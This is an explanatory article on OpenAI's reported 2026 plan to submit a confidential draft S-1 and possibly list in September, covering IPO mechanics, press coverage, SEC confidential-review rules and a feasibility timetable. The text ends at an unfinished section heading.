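# OpenAI's May 2026 plan to file confidentially for an IPO and list in September

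## What OpenAI is and how a company sells shares to the public

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In May 2026 it was still private, meaning its shares did not trade on a stock exchange. On 20 May newspapers reported that it was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, and that the shares might begin trading as early as September. OpenAI sent draft documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that reviews filings for public share sales. But it did not list in September, and by November its president was talking about listing in 2027.

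### The company in May 2026

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It is now a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. Altman is chief executive. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, will play a leading part in any listing, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). Greg Brockman, another founder, is president, and by November he was also overseeing product development, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

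The company earns money from ChatGPT subscriptions, from advertising inside the consumer version, and from businesses and software developers who pay to use its models. One of its main products for programmers is Codex, an AI agent that writes code. Announcing a fundraising on 31 March, OpenAI (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week, over 50 million of them subscribers. Revenue was running at $2 billion a month, and business customers supplied more than 40% of it. For the whole of 2025 revenue had been a little over $13 billion, according to Isaac and Metz, in *Maker of ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI, prepares to file to go public*, their New York Times report of 20 May. (They gave the 900 million as a monthly figure, but OpenAI's own count is weekly.)

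OpenAI had a small staff for a business of its size. It had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Tetley (2026) in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*.

### Valuation and market value

Two valuations of OpenAI circulated that spring, $730 billion and $852 billion, and both were correct. When a private company raises money, it agrees with the new investors on a price per share. Multiplying that price by the number of existing shares gives the pre-money valuation, and adding the new investment gives the post-money valuation. Investors committed $122 billion in OpenAI's spring round, so its pre-money valuation was $730 billion and its post-money valuation was $852 billion.

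A valuation of this kind reflects the price that a limited group of investors agreed to on one occasion. A listed company instead has a market value, or market capitalization, which is the latest share price on the exchange multiplied by the number of shares in existence. It changes whenever the share price does, and anyone can look it up. Commentators often compare the two, as Friar did when she said that OpenAI's valuation would place it among the 15 largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's shares had never traded on an exchange.

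### Why a company lists, and what it gives up

The clearest reason for OpenAI to list is to raise money. Isaac and Metz reported that the company had raised more than $180 billion in total but was still far from profitable and expected to spend $115 billion over the next four years. In an April interview, Friar said public markets are "much bigger than the private markets" and tied this to the belief that computing power gives a company a competitive advantage (Associated Press, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, ABC News, 2026). Her argument was probably weaker in the short run than it sounds, because OpenAI had just raised $122 billion without listing.

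Listing also makes it easier for existing owners to sell. Employees of a private company may hold shares worth a lot on paper but have few chances to sell them, and they often have to wait for a tender offer, an organized purchase of shares from existing holders. Early investors have the same problem, and many see an IPO as their chance to sell. Once the shares trade on an exchange, holders can sell on any trading day, subject to some restrictions in the first months.

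A public share price also lets staff see what their shares are worth, and the company can use those shares to pay for acquisitions. Friar also spoke of a "credentializing moment", meaning that the SEC regulates a public company and outsiders check its balance sheet. That might well matter to a bank or a government department about to depend on OpenAI's software.

In return, the company has to disclose much more about itself. A private company can choose which figures to publish. OpenAI announced monthly revenue and user numbers, but as of June it had not said when it planned to turn a profit. To list, a company has to publish audited accounts and describe its business, its important suppliers and customers, its significant lawsuits and the risks its managers see, all of which rivals can read. US rules let "emerging growth companies", which generally have less than $1.235 billion in revenue,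 provide two years of audited accounts instead of three, but OpenAI was far too big to qualify.

After an IPO, a US public company must keep disclosing its finances in an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and investors react to each one. On 5 May 2026, two weeks before the news about OpenAI, the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file twice-yearly interim reports instead of quarterly ones. Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer (2026) write in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* that the new form would require the same types of disclosure as Form 10-Q but cover six months. The proposal would therefore let companies report less often, but would do little to help them keep their finances private.

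Altman had worried for years about answering to public shareholders. In June 2023 he said one reason to stay private was that he might one day have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would dislike (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). In the autumn of 2025 he called an IPO the "most likely path" for the company because of its need for capital. But that December he put his excitement about running a public company at 0% and said that being public would in some ways be "really annoying" (Fortune, 2025).

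### The steps of an ordinary IPO

A company begins by choosing underwriters, the investment banks that help it prepare the offering and sell the shares. Underwriters usually earn a percentage of the offering price. For OpenAI, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working on the paperwork by May.

The company and its banks draft the registration statement with lawyers and accountants, normally on the SEC's Form S-1. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, the document that investors use to decide whether to buy. It describes the business, presents the accounts, and explains what the company will do with the money, how many shares insiders own and what rights the new shares carry. Those rights can matter a good deal. Some companies issue two classes of stock and keep the one with more votes for their founders, which leaves outside shareholders with little control even if they own much of the company.

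SEC staff then read the draft and send comments, and the company revises it until they have no more. The staff can review a draft confidentially, before the public sees it, and OpenAI took that route. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide for individual investors, the staff look for missing, unclear or contradictory disclosure. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment or guarantee that the prospectus is accurate. The company and those who helped prepare the prospectus remain responsible for its accuracy. Once the company has dealt with the comments, the staff declare the registration "effective", and the sale can go ahead.

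Shortly before the sale, the company's managers and the underwriters hold a road show, a round of meetings where they present the offering to large investors. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was holding one in early June 2026 and presenting itself as a space company focused on AI. During the weeks of a road show, the banks ask investors how many shares they want and at what price, and record the answers, called indications of interest, in an order book.

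The underwriters use the order book to recommend a price, and the company makes the final decision. Their interests only partly align. A higher price brings the company more money and the banks a larger fee, but a somewhat low price makes it easier for the banks to sell the shares to their clients, who want to buy cheaply. If the shares jump on the first day, those clients are pleased, but the company may feel that it sold too cheaply.

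Most of the shares in an IPO go to institutions and wealthy clients of the banks, at the offering price. Other people generally have to wait until trading opens on the exchange and pay the market price. Early prices can be misleading because the underwriters may buy shares in the first days to stop the price from falling too far, and because the supply of shares is small while most existing holders cannot sell.

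Employees who hold shares cannot sell them right away because they have signed a lock-up agreement, a promise to the underwriters to hold their shares for a fixed period, typically 180 days. When the lock-up expires, many shares may come up for sale at once, and the price can drop sharply. If OpenAI had listed in mid-September 2026 on the usual terms, its employees would have had to wait until about mid-March 2027 to sell.

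### A worked example

Suppose Fernhill, an invented maker of garden pumps, has 80 million shares, all held by its founder, staff and early investors. It decides to sell 20 million new ones. The order book has orders for 21 million shares at $11 each, which is barely enough, and for 50 million at $10. The underwriters recommend $10, and Fernhill agrees.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | 80 million × $10 | $800 million |
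| Money raised | 20 million × $10 | $200 million |
| Shares after the IPO | 80 million + 20 million | 100 million |
| Market value at the offering price | 100 million × $10 | $1 billion |

If the underwriters charge 5%, Fernhill pays them $10 million and keeps $190 million. The founder's 40 million shares used to be half of the company and are now 40% of it. They are worth $400 million, but the lock-up stops her from selling them. She could have sold some in the IPO as a "selling shareholder". If she had sold 5 million, the $50 million would have gone to her, not to Fernhill, and the total number of shares would have stayed at 100 million.

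On the first day of trading the price closes at $13. This gives Fernhill a market value of $1.3 billion, though it has no more cash than it had that morning. The extra $3 a share, $60 million across the 20 million new shares, went to the investors who bought at the offering price and to anyone they sold to during the day. Only those 20 million shares can trade, so trading in a fifth of the company's shares has set the value of the whole company. Six months later the lock-up ends and the other 80 million can be traded too. Some early investors sell, the price slips to $9, and the market value falls to $900 million. Fernhill still has the money it raised, but it would get less for any further shares it sold, and employees who had counted on $13 would be disappointed.

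### Outline of events

OpenAI reached the SEC review stage in 2026. Unnamed sources provided the news of 20 May and 25 June, while OpenAI or its executives spoke on the record on the other three dates.

- **20 May 2026:** The Wall Street Journal and then other outlets reported that OpenAI was preparing a confidential filing and could list as early as September.
- **8 June 2026:** OpenAI confirmed in OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had submitted a draft, and said it had not decided on timing.
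- **25 June 2026:** The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay to 2027, citing three people involved in the discussions, according to The Decoder.
- **12 September 2026:** Fortune published Altman's answer on timing, "I would say not 2026", from an interview the day before, in Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*.
- **4 November 2026:** Brockman told a Wall Street Journal conference that he believed OpenAI would be ready for an IPO in 2027, Kitson reported.

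## What the newspapers reported on 20 May 2026

The Wall Street Journal published the story first. Its unnamed sources said OpenAI was working with bankers on a draft prospectus and could file it confidentially within days or weeks, possibly as early as Friday, 22 May. Altman wanted the company to be ready to go public as soon as September, according to a summary of the Journal's article by the Indian news channel NDTV. Reuters, Bloomberg, the New York Times, the Financial Times and CNBC soon published their own versions.

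### How six outlets told it

Reuters' first item, by Shetti, repeated the Journal's account, including the Friday date, and said Reuters could not independently verify it. Later that day, *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing* (Wang, Shetti and Biswas, 2026) cited one person familiar with the matter, who confirmed the September target and the two main banks. One syndicated copy is timed 11:35 a.m., so Reuters probably took a few hours at most to find its own source. This person said only that OpenAI would file "in the coming weeks", without mentioning Friday. A fuller version, published by The Manila Times as *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO* (2026), cited two sources for the September date and the banks, but still only one for the filing.

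Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) also relied on one person, who asked not to be named because the information was private. That person put the listing "sometime in the fall", which is less specific than September. Isaac and Metz of the New York Times relied on two people, neither of whom had permission to speak about private discussions.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired lawyers at the firm Cooley, was aiming for a valuation above $1 trillion, and might file on Friday, according to Durán's *OpenAI preparing imminent IPO filing eyeing September debut with GS, MS leading*. CNBC reported that the filing could come that week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is about to file for an IPO*.

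| Outlet | Unnamed sources | When OpenAI would file | When it would list | Advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, relayed by NDTV | "People familiar with the matter" | Within days or weeks, possibly Friday | Altman's goal was to be ready as soon as September | Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley |
| Reuters, by Wang and colleagues | One, later two | In the coming weeks | As early as September | Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley |
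| Bloomberg | One | In the coming weeks, as soon as Friday | In the fall | Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley |
| New York Times, by Isaac and Metz | Two | In the coming weeks | As soon as September, if the filing came soon | Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley |
| Financial Times, relayed by Durán | More than one | As early as Friday | As soon as September | Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Cooley |
| CNBC, relayed by The Next Web | Not stated | As soon as that week | In the fall, possibly September | Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley |

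The six outlets' reports cannot be counted as six independent confirmations. Only a small circle of executives, directors, bankers and lawyers could have known the plan, and readers cannot tell whether one of them spoke to several reporters that morning. But Reuters, Bloomberg and the New York Times each found at least one person to confirm the plan, and the differences over dates suggest that they did more than copy the Journal. The evidence for the filing was therefore much stronger than the evidence for the Friday date.

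Other sites repeated the news less carefully. Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI preparing to file for IPO within days (Report)* credited the Friday date to the Journal, Bloomberg and Reuters, although Reuters' only source for it was the Journal. Nayar (2026), in *OpenAI Is Laying Groundwork For A $1 Trillion September IPO*, wrote that early discussions pointed to raising at least $60 billion, the same figure Reuters had published seven months earlier.

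NDTV's list of five banks was also confusing, because it was probably SpaceX's line-up but a reader could easily take it as OpenAI's. The list, which NDTV attributed to CNBC, came after a sentence about SpaceX's IPO. It put Goldman Sachs in the "lead left" position, the underwriter with the main responsibility for running the offering, followed by Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase. Nine days later, OpenAI was still talking to Citigroup and JPMorgan about joining its IPO, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Said to Discuss Adding Citigroup, JPMorgan to IPO Lineup* (2026).

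The accounts also used different valuations. Reuters gave the post-money valuation of $852 billion, and the New York Times gave the pre-money valuation of $730 billion. The Financial Times gave the valuation OpenAI hoped to get from public investors, more than $1 trillion, which no investor had yet agreed to.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI gave the Journal and the New York Times the same two sentences, which Quartz reported as "As part of normal governance, we regularly evaluate a range of strategic options" and "Our focus remains on execution." Bloomberg's version left out the words about governance. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment.

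In this answer, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that it planned to file, was drafting a prospectus, had hired Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, or was aiming to list in September. It did not mention a valuation.

OpenAI did not deny the reports. It had been willing to dispute press coverage in April, when the Journal reported that Altman and Friar disagreed over spending on computing power and both publicly called the idea "ridiculous". OpenAI's bland response on 20 May therefore gave the new reports a little support.

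In October 2025, when Reuters first asked about a trillion-dollar IPO, an OpenAI spokesperson said that an IPO was "not our focus" and that "we could not possibly have set a date". By May 2026, nobody at the company was saying this on the record.

### The cautions in the reports

Four of the six accounts warned that the timing was uncertain, though the Reuters reports did not. The Journal's sources said the plans might change. Bloomberg's source named Friday as a possible filing date but was unsure of the exact timing. Isaac and Metz wrote that the timing was "in flux" and that OpenAI was watching the stock market closely. The Financial Times reported that the date could also depend on how SpaceX's shares performed after that company's listing, which the paper expected in June.

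September was the earliest date in these accounts, and it was conditional. Isaac and Metz wrote that an IPO could happen then if OpenAI filed soon. The Journal described a goal of being ready by September, which would still leave OpenAI free to decide against listing. Headlines such as Nayar's "$1 Trillion September IPO" omitted these conditions and combined a price and a date that nobody at OpenAI had announced.

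Quartz reported that Friar, in an earlier CNBC interview, had called behaving like a public company "good hygiene" for a business of OpenAI's size but had not committed to a timetable.

### Earlier reports of an IPO

OpenAI was already making early preparations for an IPO in late October 2025, just after it had restructured, according to three people cited in Reuters' *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025). It was considering filing as soon as the second half of 2026 and had looked at raising $60 billion or more. Friar had told some associates that the company was aiming to list in 2027, while some advisers thought it could list around late 2026. Reuters credited the Journal with first reporting that a listing might come as early as 2027.

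On 29 January 2026 the Journal reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter of 2026, earlier than previously reported. The company had begun informal talks with banks and was building up its finance team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team*. It had hired Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer and Cynthia Gaylor to oversee investor relations. Executives worried that Anthropic, the rival AI company behind the Claude models, would list first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first*.

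In March OpenAI picked two law firms, Cooley and Wachtell Lipton Rosen & Katz, to prepare for an IPO, according to The Information's *OpenAI Selects Law Firms Cooley, Wachtell for IPO Prep*. Companies usually choose lawyers before banks, so by May the appointment of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley was expected. The Financial Times added little by naming Cooley, because The Information had already reported its selection.

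In early April, Axios' *Why Anthropic and OpenAI want to go public* (2026) said each company hoped to list later in the year and to do so before the other. It also noted that private technology companies could still raise money, and let their staff and investors sell shares, without an IPO.

On 28 April, Harrison Rolfes, who covers large private companies for the data firm PitchBook, published *OpenAI: The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (Rolfes, 2026). The note moved the realistic window for an OpenAI IPO from the fourth quarter of 2026 to mid- or late 2027. Rolfes wrote that the company had missed several monthly revenue targets and that investors would want several more quarters of good results before they trusted it to pay for its computing commitments. The September date in the Journal's report three weeks later was earlier than almost any date previously suggested, and more than half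 a year earlier than Rolfes thought realistic.

### Why 20 May

A court verdict helps explain the timing. On Monday 18 May, a federal jury in Oakland rejected Musk's lawsuit challenging OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. Investors would have been reluctant to buy shares while a court might still undo the company's structure. The verdict reduced that risk but did not remove it, because Musk said he would appeal.

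The other event was SpaceX's IPO. The market expected SpaceX to publish its registration statement later on the 20th, and the company did so, according to PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026). Wang and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's plan threatened to upstage the SpaceX filing. One of the Financial Times' sources spoke of "a lot of gamesmanship" between the companies. There is no evidence of who spoke to the Journal or why, so the timing doesn't establish that someone leaked the plan to overshadow Musk's filing. The verdict alone could explain the date. If OpenAI was waiting for the trial to end before it filed, its bankers and lawyers would have become busy that week anyway.

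### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

Kat Liu, a vice president at the IPO research firm IPOX, told Reuters that the court verdict "removed a major obstacle to an IPO" and probably made OpenAI confident enough to move faster. Liu also saw an advantage in filing around the same time as SpaceX, because OpenAI would face less scrutiny and could tell its own story. But fund managers would then compare the two companies directly, which might not help the one with the weaker accounts.

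Others thought the main reason was competition with Anthropic. Dan Ives, head of technology research at the brokerage Wedbush Securities, called reaching the public markets first "very important, given this arms race going on". The Next Web gave the usual argument for listing first. Large funds have a limited amount to invest in AI companies, and the first big company to list may take much of it. That company also sets a price that investors will use to judge the next.

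Rolfes had made the point about price in April. Investors often value a fast-growing company as a multiple of its annual revenue. OpenAI's revenue of $2 billion a month came to $24 billion a year, so a valuation of $1 trillion would have been about 42 times revenue. If Anthropic listed first and investors paid a hypothetical 30 times its revenue, OpenAI's bankers would have to justify 42. If they failed, the same multiple of 30 would value OpenAI at $720 billion, less than its latest private valuation. Rolfes expected Anthropic to look better in the comparison because it had committed to far less spending on computing relative to its size.

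Listing first might also have helped OpenAI compete for computing power. When Anthropic announced its own confidential filing on 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) argued that whichever company raised public money first would have an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and staff. That is plausible, though OpenAI needed cash less urgently after its spring fundraising.

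The argument for waiting is that the company that goes first has to publish its accounts while its rival's are still secret. The rival can then see which numbers worry investors and regulators, and adjust its own prospectus. Rolfes argued this in June in Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026), saying that if Anthropic released extensive information while OpenAI was still early in its review, attention might shift to Anthropic and OpenAI could benefit. This is in tension with the April note, but both can be true, because a company that goes second can prepare better answers but may still have to accept a price its rival has set. The price was probably the bigger concern for OpenAI, because it wanted investors to value it at a trillion dollars.

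The Journal and the Financial Times both reported that OpenAI's two top executives disagreed about when to list. Altman was pushing to list before Anthropic, and Friar wanted to go more slowly. In April they said in a joint statement that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", but this does not settle whether they agreed on the date of an IPO. Rolfes read their denial as a sign that the report of a disagreement was "usually close to accurate". That seems too strong, since executives also deny false reports.

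People betting on whether OpenAI or Anthropic would list first took the Journal's report as good news for OpenAI. On Kalshi, a site where users trade on future events, the implied chance that OpenAI would list first rose from 32% to 83%, according to The Next Web. On Polymarket, a similar site, the chance of Anthropic listing first fell from 69% to 20% within hours. The report was about a filing, and traders seem to have given little weight to its warnings about timing. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own filing, before OpenAI had announced anything.

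### How the claims held up

| Claim on 20 May | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI was preparing a confidential filing | Correct. OpenAI confirmed it on 8 June. |
| It would file in the coming weeks | Correct. The confirmation came 19 days after the reports. |
| It might file on Friday 22 May | Unconfirmed, and probably wrong. |
| Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working on it | Later reports agreed. OpenAI named no banks on 8 June. |
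| It could list in September, or in the fall | It did not. On 11 September Altman said "not 2026". |
| It was aiming for more than $1 trillion | Later reports agreed about the aim, but no IPO has tested the price. |
| Altman wanted to list before Anthropic | Anthropic announced its filing a week before OpenAI did. |
| Friar wanted to go more slowly | The delay fits her reported view. |

The filing date is the hardest of these to settle. investingLive (2026) stated as fact that OpenAI submitted its draft on 22 May, which would match the Friday prediction. But on 29 May Bloomberg still expected the filing "within weeks", and on 1 June it wrote that Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI by filing. A July PitchBook note gave the date as 8 June, but that was the day of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI said only that it had "recently submitted" the draft. A date between 29 May and 8 June fits this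 evidence best. An earlier date is possible, because a company can submit a confidential draft without announcing it, and Bloomberg's 29 May statement referred to its earlier reporting. The Journal and Bloomberg had said only that OpenAI *might* file that Friday, so a later date would not make their reports false.

Later coverage matched the reports about the banks more closely. In July, PitchBook (2026) still listed Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as leading the offering. investingLive added JPMorgan as a third lead bank, which is consistent with the talks Bloomberg reported in late May.

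The sources of 20 May may well have described both the September date and the trillion-dollar target accurately, but the two turned out to be hard to combine. According to PitchBook's July note, OpenAI's advisers reportedly gave its managers a choice in late June between listing in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to try for the full amount. Altman reportedly refused to lower the target.

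## How a confidential filing works and what OpenAI submitted

OpenAI confirmed on Monday 8 June that it had sent a draft to the SEC, but it did not mention September. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," OpenAI wrote. The company had not decided on timing and said a listing "may be a while", because some things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. But it called the choice a complicated set of trade-offs, and submitting the draft gave it the option to list sooner if that turned out to be best.

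OpenAI did not say what would be easier as a private company. One possibility is making a decision investors would dislike, which Altman said in 2023 he might one day have to do. OpenAI sounded much less eager to list in the notice than in the reports of 20 May, which said Altman was pushing for September. The notice was closer to what Friar had told the Associated Press in April, "I want us to be ready," according to Fortune (2026).

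Altman published a separate statement at about the same time as the notice. According to Fortune, he set out three goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", meaning an AI that surpasses humans at many tasks.

### What OpenAI was allowed to announce

US law bars a company from offering shares to the public before it has filed a registration statement, and regulators interpret "offer" so broadly that an enthusiastic interview about the coming IPO could count. Sending the SEC a confidential draft does not lift the ban, because a draft is not legally a filing, according to staff answers in the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024). So OpenAI still could not promote its shares on 8 June.

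Rule 135 allowed OpenAI to publish a short notice, and the notice's legal paragraph cited the rule. Such a notice may give the company's name, the type and amount of securities, the expected timing and the purpose of the sale. It must state that it is not an offer, and it may not name the underwriters. That restriction is enough to explain why OpenAI's notice didn't mention Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, so the omission is not evidence against reports that they were working on the IPO.

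Anthropic had used the same rule a week earlier, with a more conventional notice. Anthropic (2026) said it had submitted a draft for a proposed IPO of its common stock, that it had not yet set the number of shares or the price, and that the offering would depend on market conditions. OpenAI's notice did not mention shares or a price, and its comments about leaks and trade-offs are unusual for this kind of document.

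Announcing the draft carried a small legal risk. The SEC staff warn that a public statement about an offering may affect whether the agency can withhold the draft if someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. OpenAI seems to have thought a leak was the bigger risk, which was reasonable given how much newspapers had already learned from unnamed sources.

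### When OpenAI submitted the draft

Anthropic gave the date of its submission, 1 June, but OpenAI did not, and the most likely range is still 29 May to 8 June. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) stated that the company filed on 8 June, but that is doubtful because OpenAI used the word "recently". Oelofse (2026), in *OpenAI files IPO paperwork, eyes stock market debut*, more carefully reported that OpenAI had announced on Monday that it "has filed".

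The exact date will probably come out if OpenAI goes ahead with the IPO, because a company has to publish its first confidential draft and every later version along with its public S-1. If OpenAI abandons the filing, the date may never come out.

### From the first draft to the public S-1

The company uploads its draft to EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, using a category reserved for drafts. In a cover letter, it agrees to publish the documents by the SEC's deadline. The SEC then confirms that it has received the draft and tells the company which SEC office will review it.

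The draft must be "substantially complete", but it does not need signatures or the auditors' formal consent to the use of their reports. The company pays no registration fee until it files publicly. Headlines saying that OpenAI had "filed" for an IPO were slightly wrong, because it had only submitted a draft.

A company can also leave out accounts that it reasonably believes will be out of date by the time it files publicly. A draft submitted in late May would ordinarily need accounts for January to March. If OpenAI expected to publish its S-1 in late August, it could have left these out, because accounts for January to June would have replaced them by then.

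Staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance read the draft and reply with a comment letter, a numbered list of questions and requests. They might ask OpenAI how it counts weekly users, for example, and whether someone with two accounts counts twice. The company answers each point in a letter and submits an amended draft. There may be several rounds, and the public sees none of this during the review.

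At least 15 days before the road show, the company must publicly file the S-1, the first draft and all the amended drafts, so investors can see what changed. The public S-1 must be complete, with signatures, signed audit reports and the fee. If the company holds no road show, the deadline is 15 days before the registration takes effect.

SEC staff publish their comment letters and the company's replies no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so investors who buy at the offering price have to decide without seeing what the SEC asked. If Anthropic's registration took effect the day before its shares began trading in November, the staff could publish its letters from about 17 December. OpenAI could then see what the staff had asked its closest rival and revise its own draft accordingly.

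### Why OpenAI could use this process

Congress created the confidential route in 2012, through the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, for emerging growth companies. These are smaller companies that can follow lighter accounting rules, which OpenAI is too big to use.

OpenAI relies instead on an SEC staff policy. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) announced that the staff would review drafts from companies of any size starting on 10 July 2017. The review is much the same for large and small companies, but large ones have a weaker right to secrecy.

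The law firm Cooley (2024), which also advises OpenAI, explains on its blog that under the JOBS Act nobody can compel the SEC to release an emerging growth company's draft. A larger company has to rely instead on a general exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for trade secrets and confidential business information. The SEC staff suggest that such a company request confidential treatment under Rule 83 and print a notice of the request at the top of every page. OpenAI's unpublished accounts appear to fall under the exemption, so the difference probably matters little in practice.

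The policy is also easier to change than a law. The staff's published answers are not formal rules, and the staff said in 2017 that they might limit or end the policy. So far they have only widened it. In March 2025 they opened confidential review to more kinds of registration, including share sales by companies that had been public for years. They did not change the IPO process or the 15-day deadline, according to the law firm Fried Frank (2025).

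One of the 2025 changes does let a company in OpenAI's position leave its underwriters' names out of the first draft, provided it adds them in later ones, according to Goodwin's *The SEC Staff Enhances Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025). Fried Frank notes that companies were already doing this. OpenAI could therefore have submitted its first draft while still negotiating with banks, as it was with Citigroup and JPMorgan in late May.

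### What changed in 2026

The confidential process for an ordinary IPO did not change in 2026. On 8 September the staff extended it to issuers of asset-backed securities, which are investments that pay out from pools of loans, but this does not affect OpenAI. *Draft Registration Statements* (Dunshee, 2026) quotes the announcement, which repeated the 15-day deadline. The deadline therefore still applied in September, when OpenAI had hoped to list.

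The SEC also proposed much larger changes on 19 May, the day before the news about OpenAI, which could affect what OpenAI has to disclose if it lists in 2027. A company's size now largely determines how much it must report. Under the proposal, every newly listed company would have lighter requirements for at least five years, whatever its size, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026).

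Even a company worth a trillion dollars could then provide two years of audited accounts instead of three. If OpenAI's prospectus had accounts up to the end of 2026, investors would not get the figures for 2024. OpenAI could also wait at least five years before an outside auditor had to check its internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. It would have to disclose the pay of three top executives instead of five. Investors might miss the check on internal controls most, because OpenAI has grown very fast and has never had to report as a public company.

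The SEC might adopt final rules before the end of 2026, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes reforms to registered offerings and public company reporting framework*. The SEC's *Comments on Registered Offering Reform* shows that its staff were still meeting law firms and trade groups about the proposal in October, so the existing rules applied to any listing in September. The proposal would also keep the stronger right to secrecy limited to emerging growth companies, so OpenAI would not gain it.

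### Private talks with large investors

While its draft is confidential, a company can find out whether big investors would buy its shares. Rule 163B, which the SEC (2019) adopted in September 2019, lets any company speak or write to certain institutions about a possible offering before or after it files, which bankers call testing the waters. The institutions are mostly large fund managers, banks, insurers and pension funds. Individual investors do not qualify, regardless of their wealth.

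In a typical meeting, executives might show a fund manager some of the company's figures and ask what she thinks of the business, what worries her and roughly what valuation she would consider. She cannot place an order. If several funds say that a trillion dollars is too much, the company learns this without public embarrassment and can lower its price, wait or cancel the listing.

The SEC treats these conversations as offers, so a company can face legal claims if it misleads the investors. But the company doesn't have to file anything about them, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI held any. In late June, OpenAI's advisers reportedly told managers that a 2026 listing would mean accepting a valuation of less than $1 trillion. They may have been passing on what investors had said, or they may have estimated it from the share prices of other companies.

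The JOBS Act lets only emerging growth companies test the waters, but Rule 163B separately lets larger companies do much the same thing. The staff's 2024 answers can cause confusion here because the staff correctly answer "No" when asked whether a large company may test the waters under the JOBS Act.

### Could OpenAI have listed in September?

The only fixed waiting period is the 15 days before the road show. The rest of the timing depends on how many questions the staff ask, how quickly the company answers and when it wants to sell. The timetable below assumes a submission on Friday 29 May and two full rounds of comments. The length of each stage is also an assumption, apart from the 15-day minimum.

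| Step | Assumed length | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| SEC staff read the first draft and send comments | 28 days | 26 June |
| OpenAI replies and submits a second draft | 14 days | 10 July |
| Staff send a second set of comments | 14 days | 24 July |
| OpenAI replies and adds its accounts for April to June | 21 days | 14 August |
| Staff settle the last points and OpenAI publishes its S-1 | 7 days | 21 August |
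| Public waiting period | 18 days | 8 September |
| Road show and pricing | 9 days | 17 September |
| Shares start trading | 1 day | 18 September |

The total is 112 days, or 16 weeks. The waiting period is longer than 15 days because the fifteenth day falls on the Saturday of Labor Day weekend, when few fund managers would be at work.

The timetable includes new accounts because US rules generally require the latest figures in a prospectus to be less than about four and a half months old. Accounts to the end of March would have been too old by mid-August. To list in September, OpenAI had to close its books for June, have the figures reviewed and add them to the draft within about six weeks. Public companies do this every quarter, but OpenAI had never had to meet such a deadline.

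This schedule leaves 12 days to spare before the end of September. Another round of comments, with two weeks for the staff and two for OpenAI, would have pushed the first day of trading to 16 October. The submission date matters less, since starting on 22 May would have allowed trading from about 11 September, and starting on 8 June from about 28 September. The staff consider reasonable requests to work faster, but OpenAI's accounts are complicated, so it could hardly count on an easy review.

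SpaceX's listing is a check on the timetable's last few steps. SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May, so it could start its road show from 4 June, and it was holding one in early June. It went public that month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so it took at most 41 days to go from publishing its S-1 to trading. The timetable allows OpenAI 28 days for the same steps, which would have been fast but possible.

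Anthropic took much longer overall. It submitted its draft on 1 June, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* gives 19 November as its first day of trading. That is 171 days, 59 more than the timetable allows. At Anthropic's pace, a draft submitted on 29 May would have led to a listing on 16 November, and one submitted on 8 June to a listing on 26 November, which was Thanksgiving, when US stock exchanges close.

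Anthropic's 171 days include any time it chose to wait for a better market, so they do not measure how long the SEC took. But Anthropic had also hoped to list before its rival, and it still needed until November. OpenAI could have listed in September if almost everything had gone smoothly. That was close to the earliest date it could have managed, so the newspapers were right to write "as soon as September".

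### What stays secret, and what OpenAI had committed to

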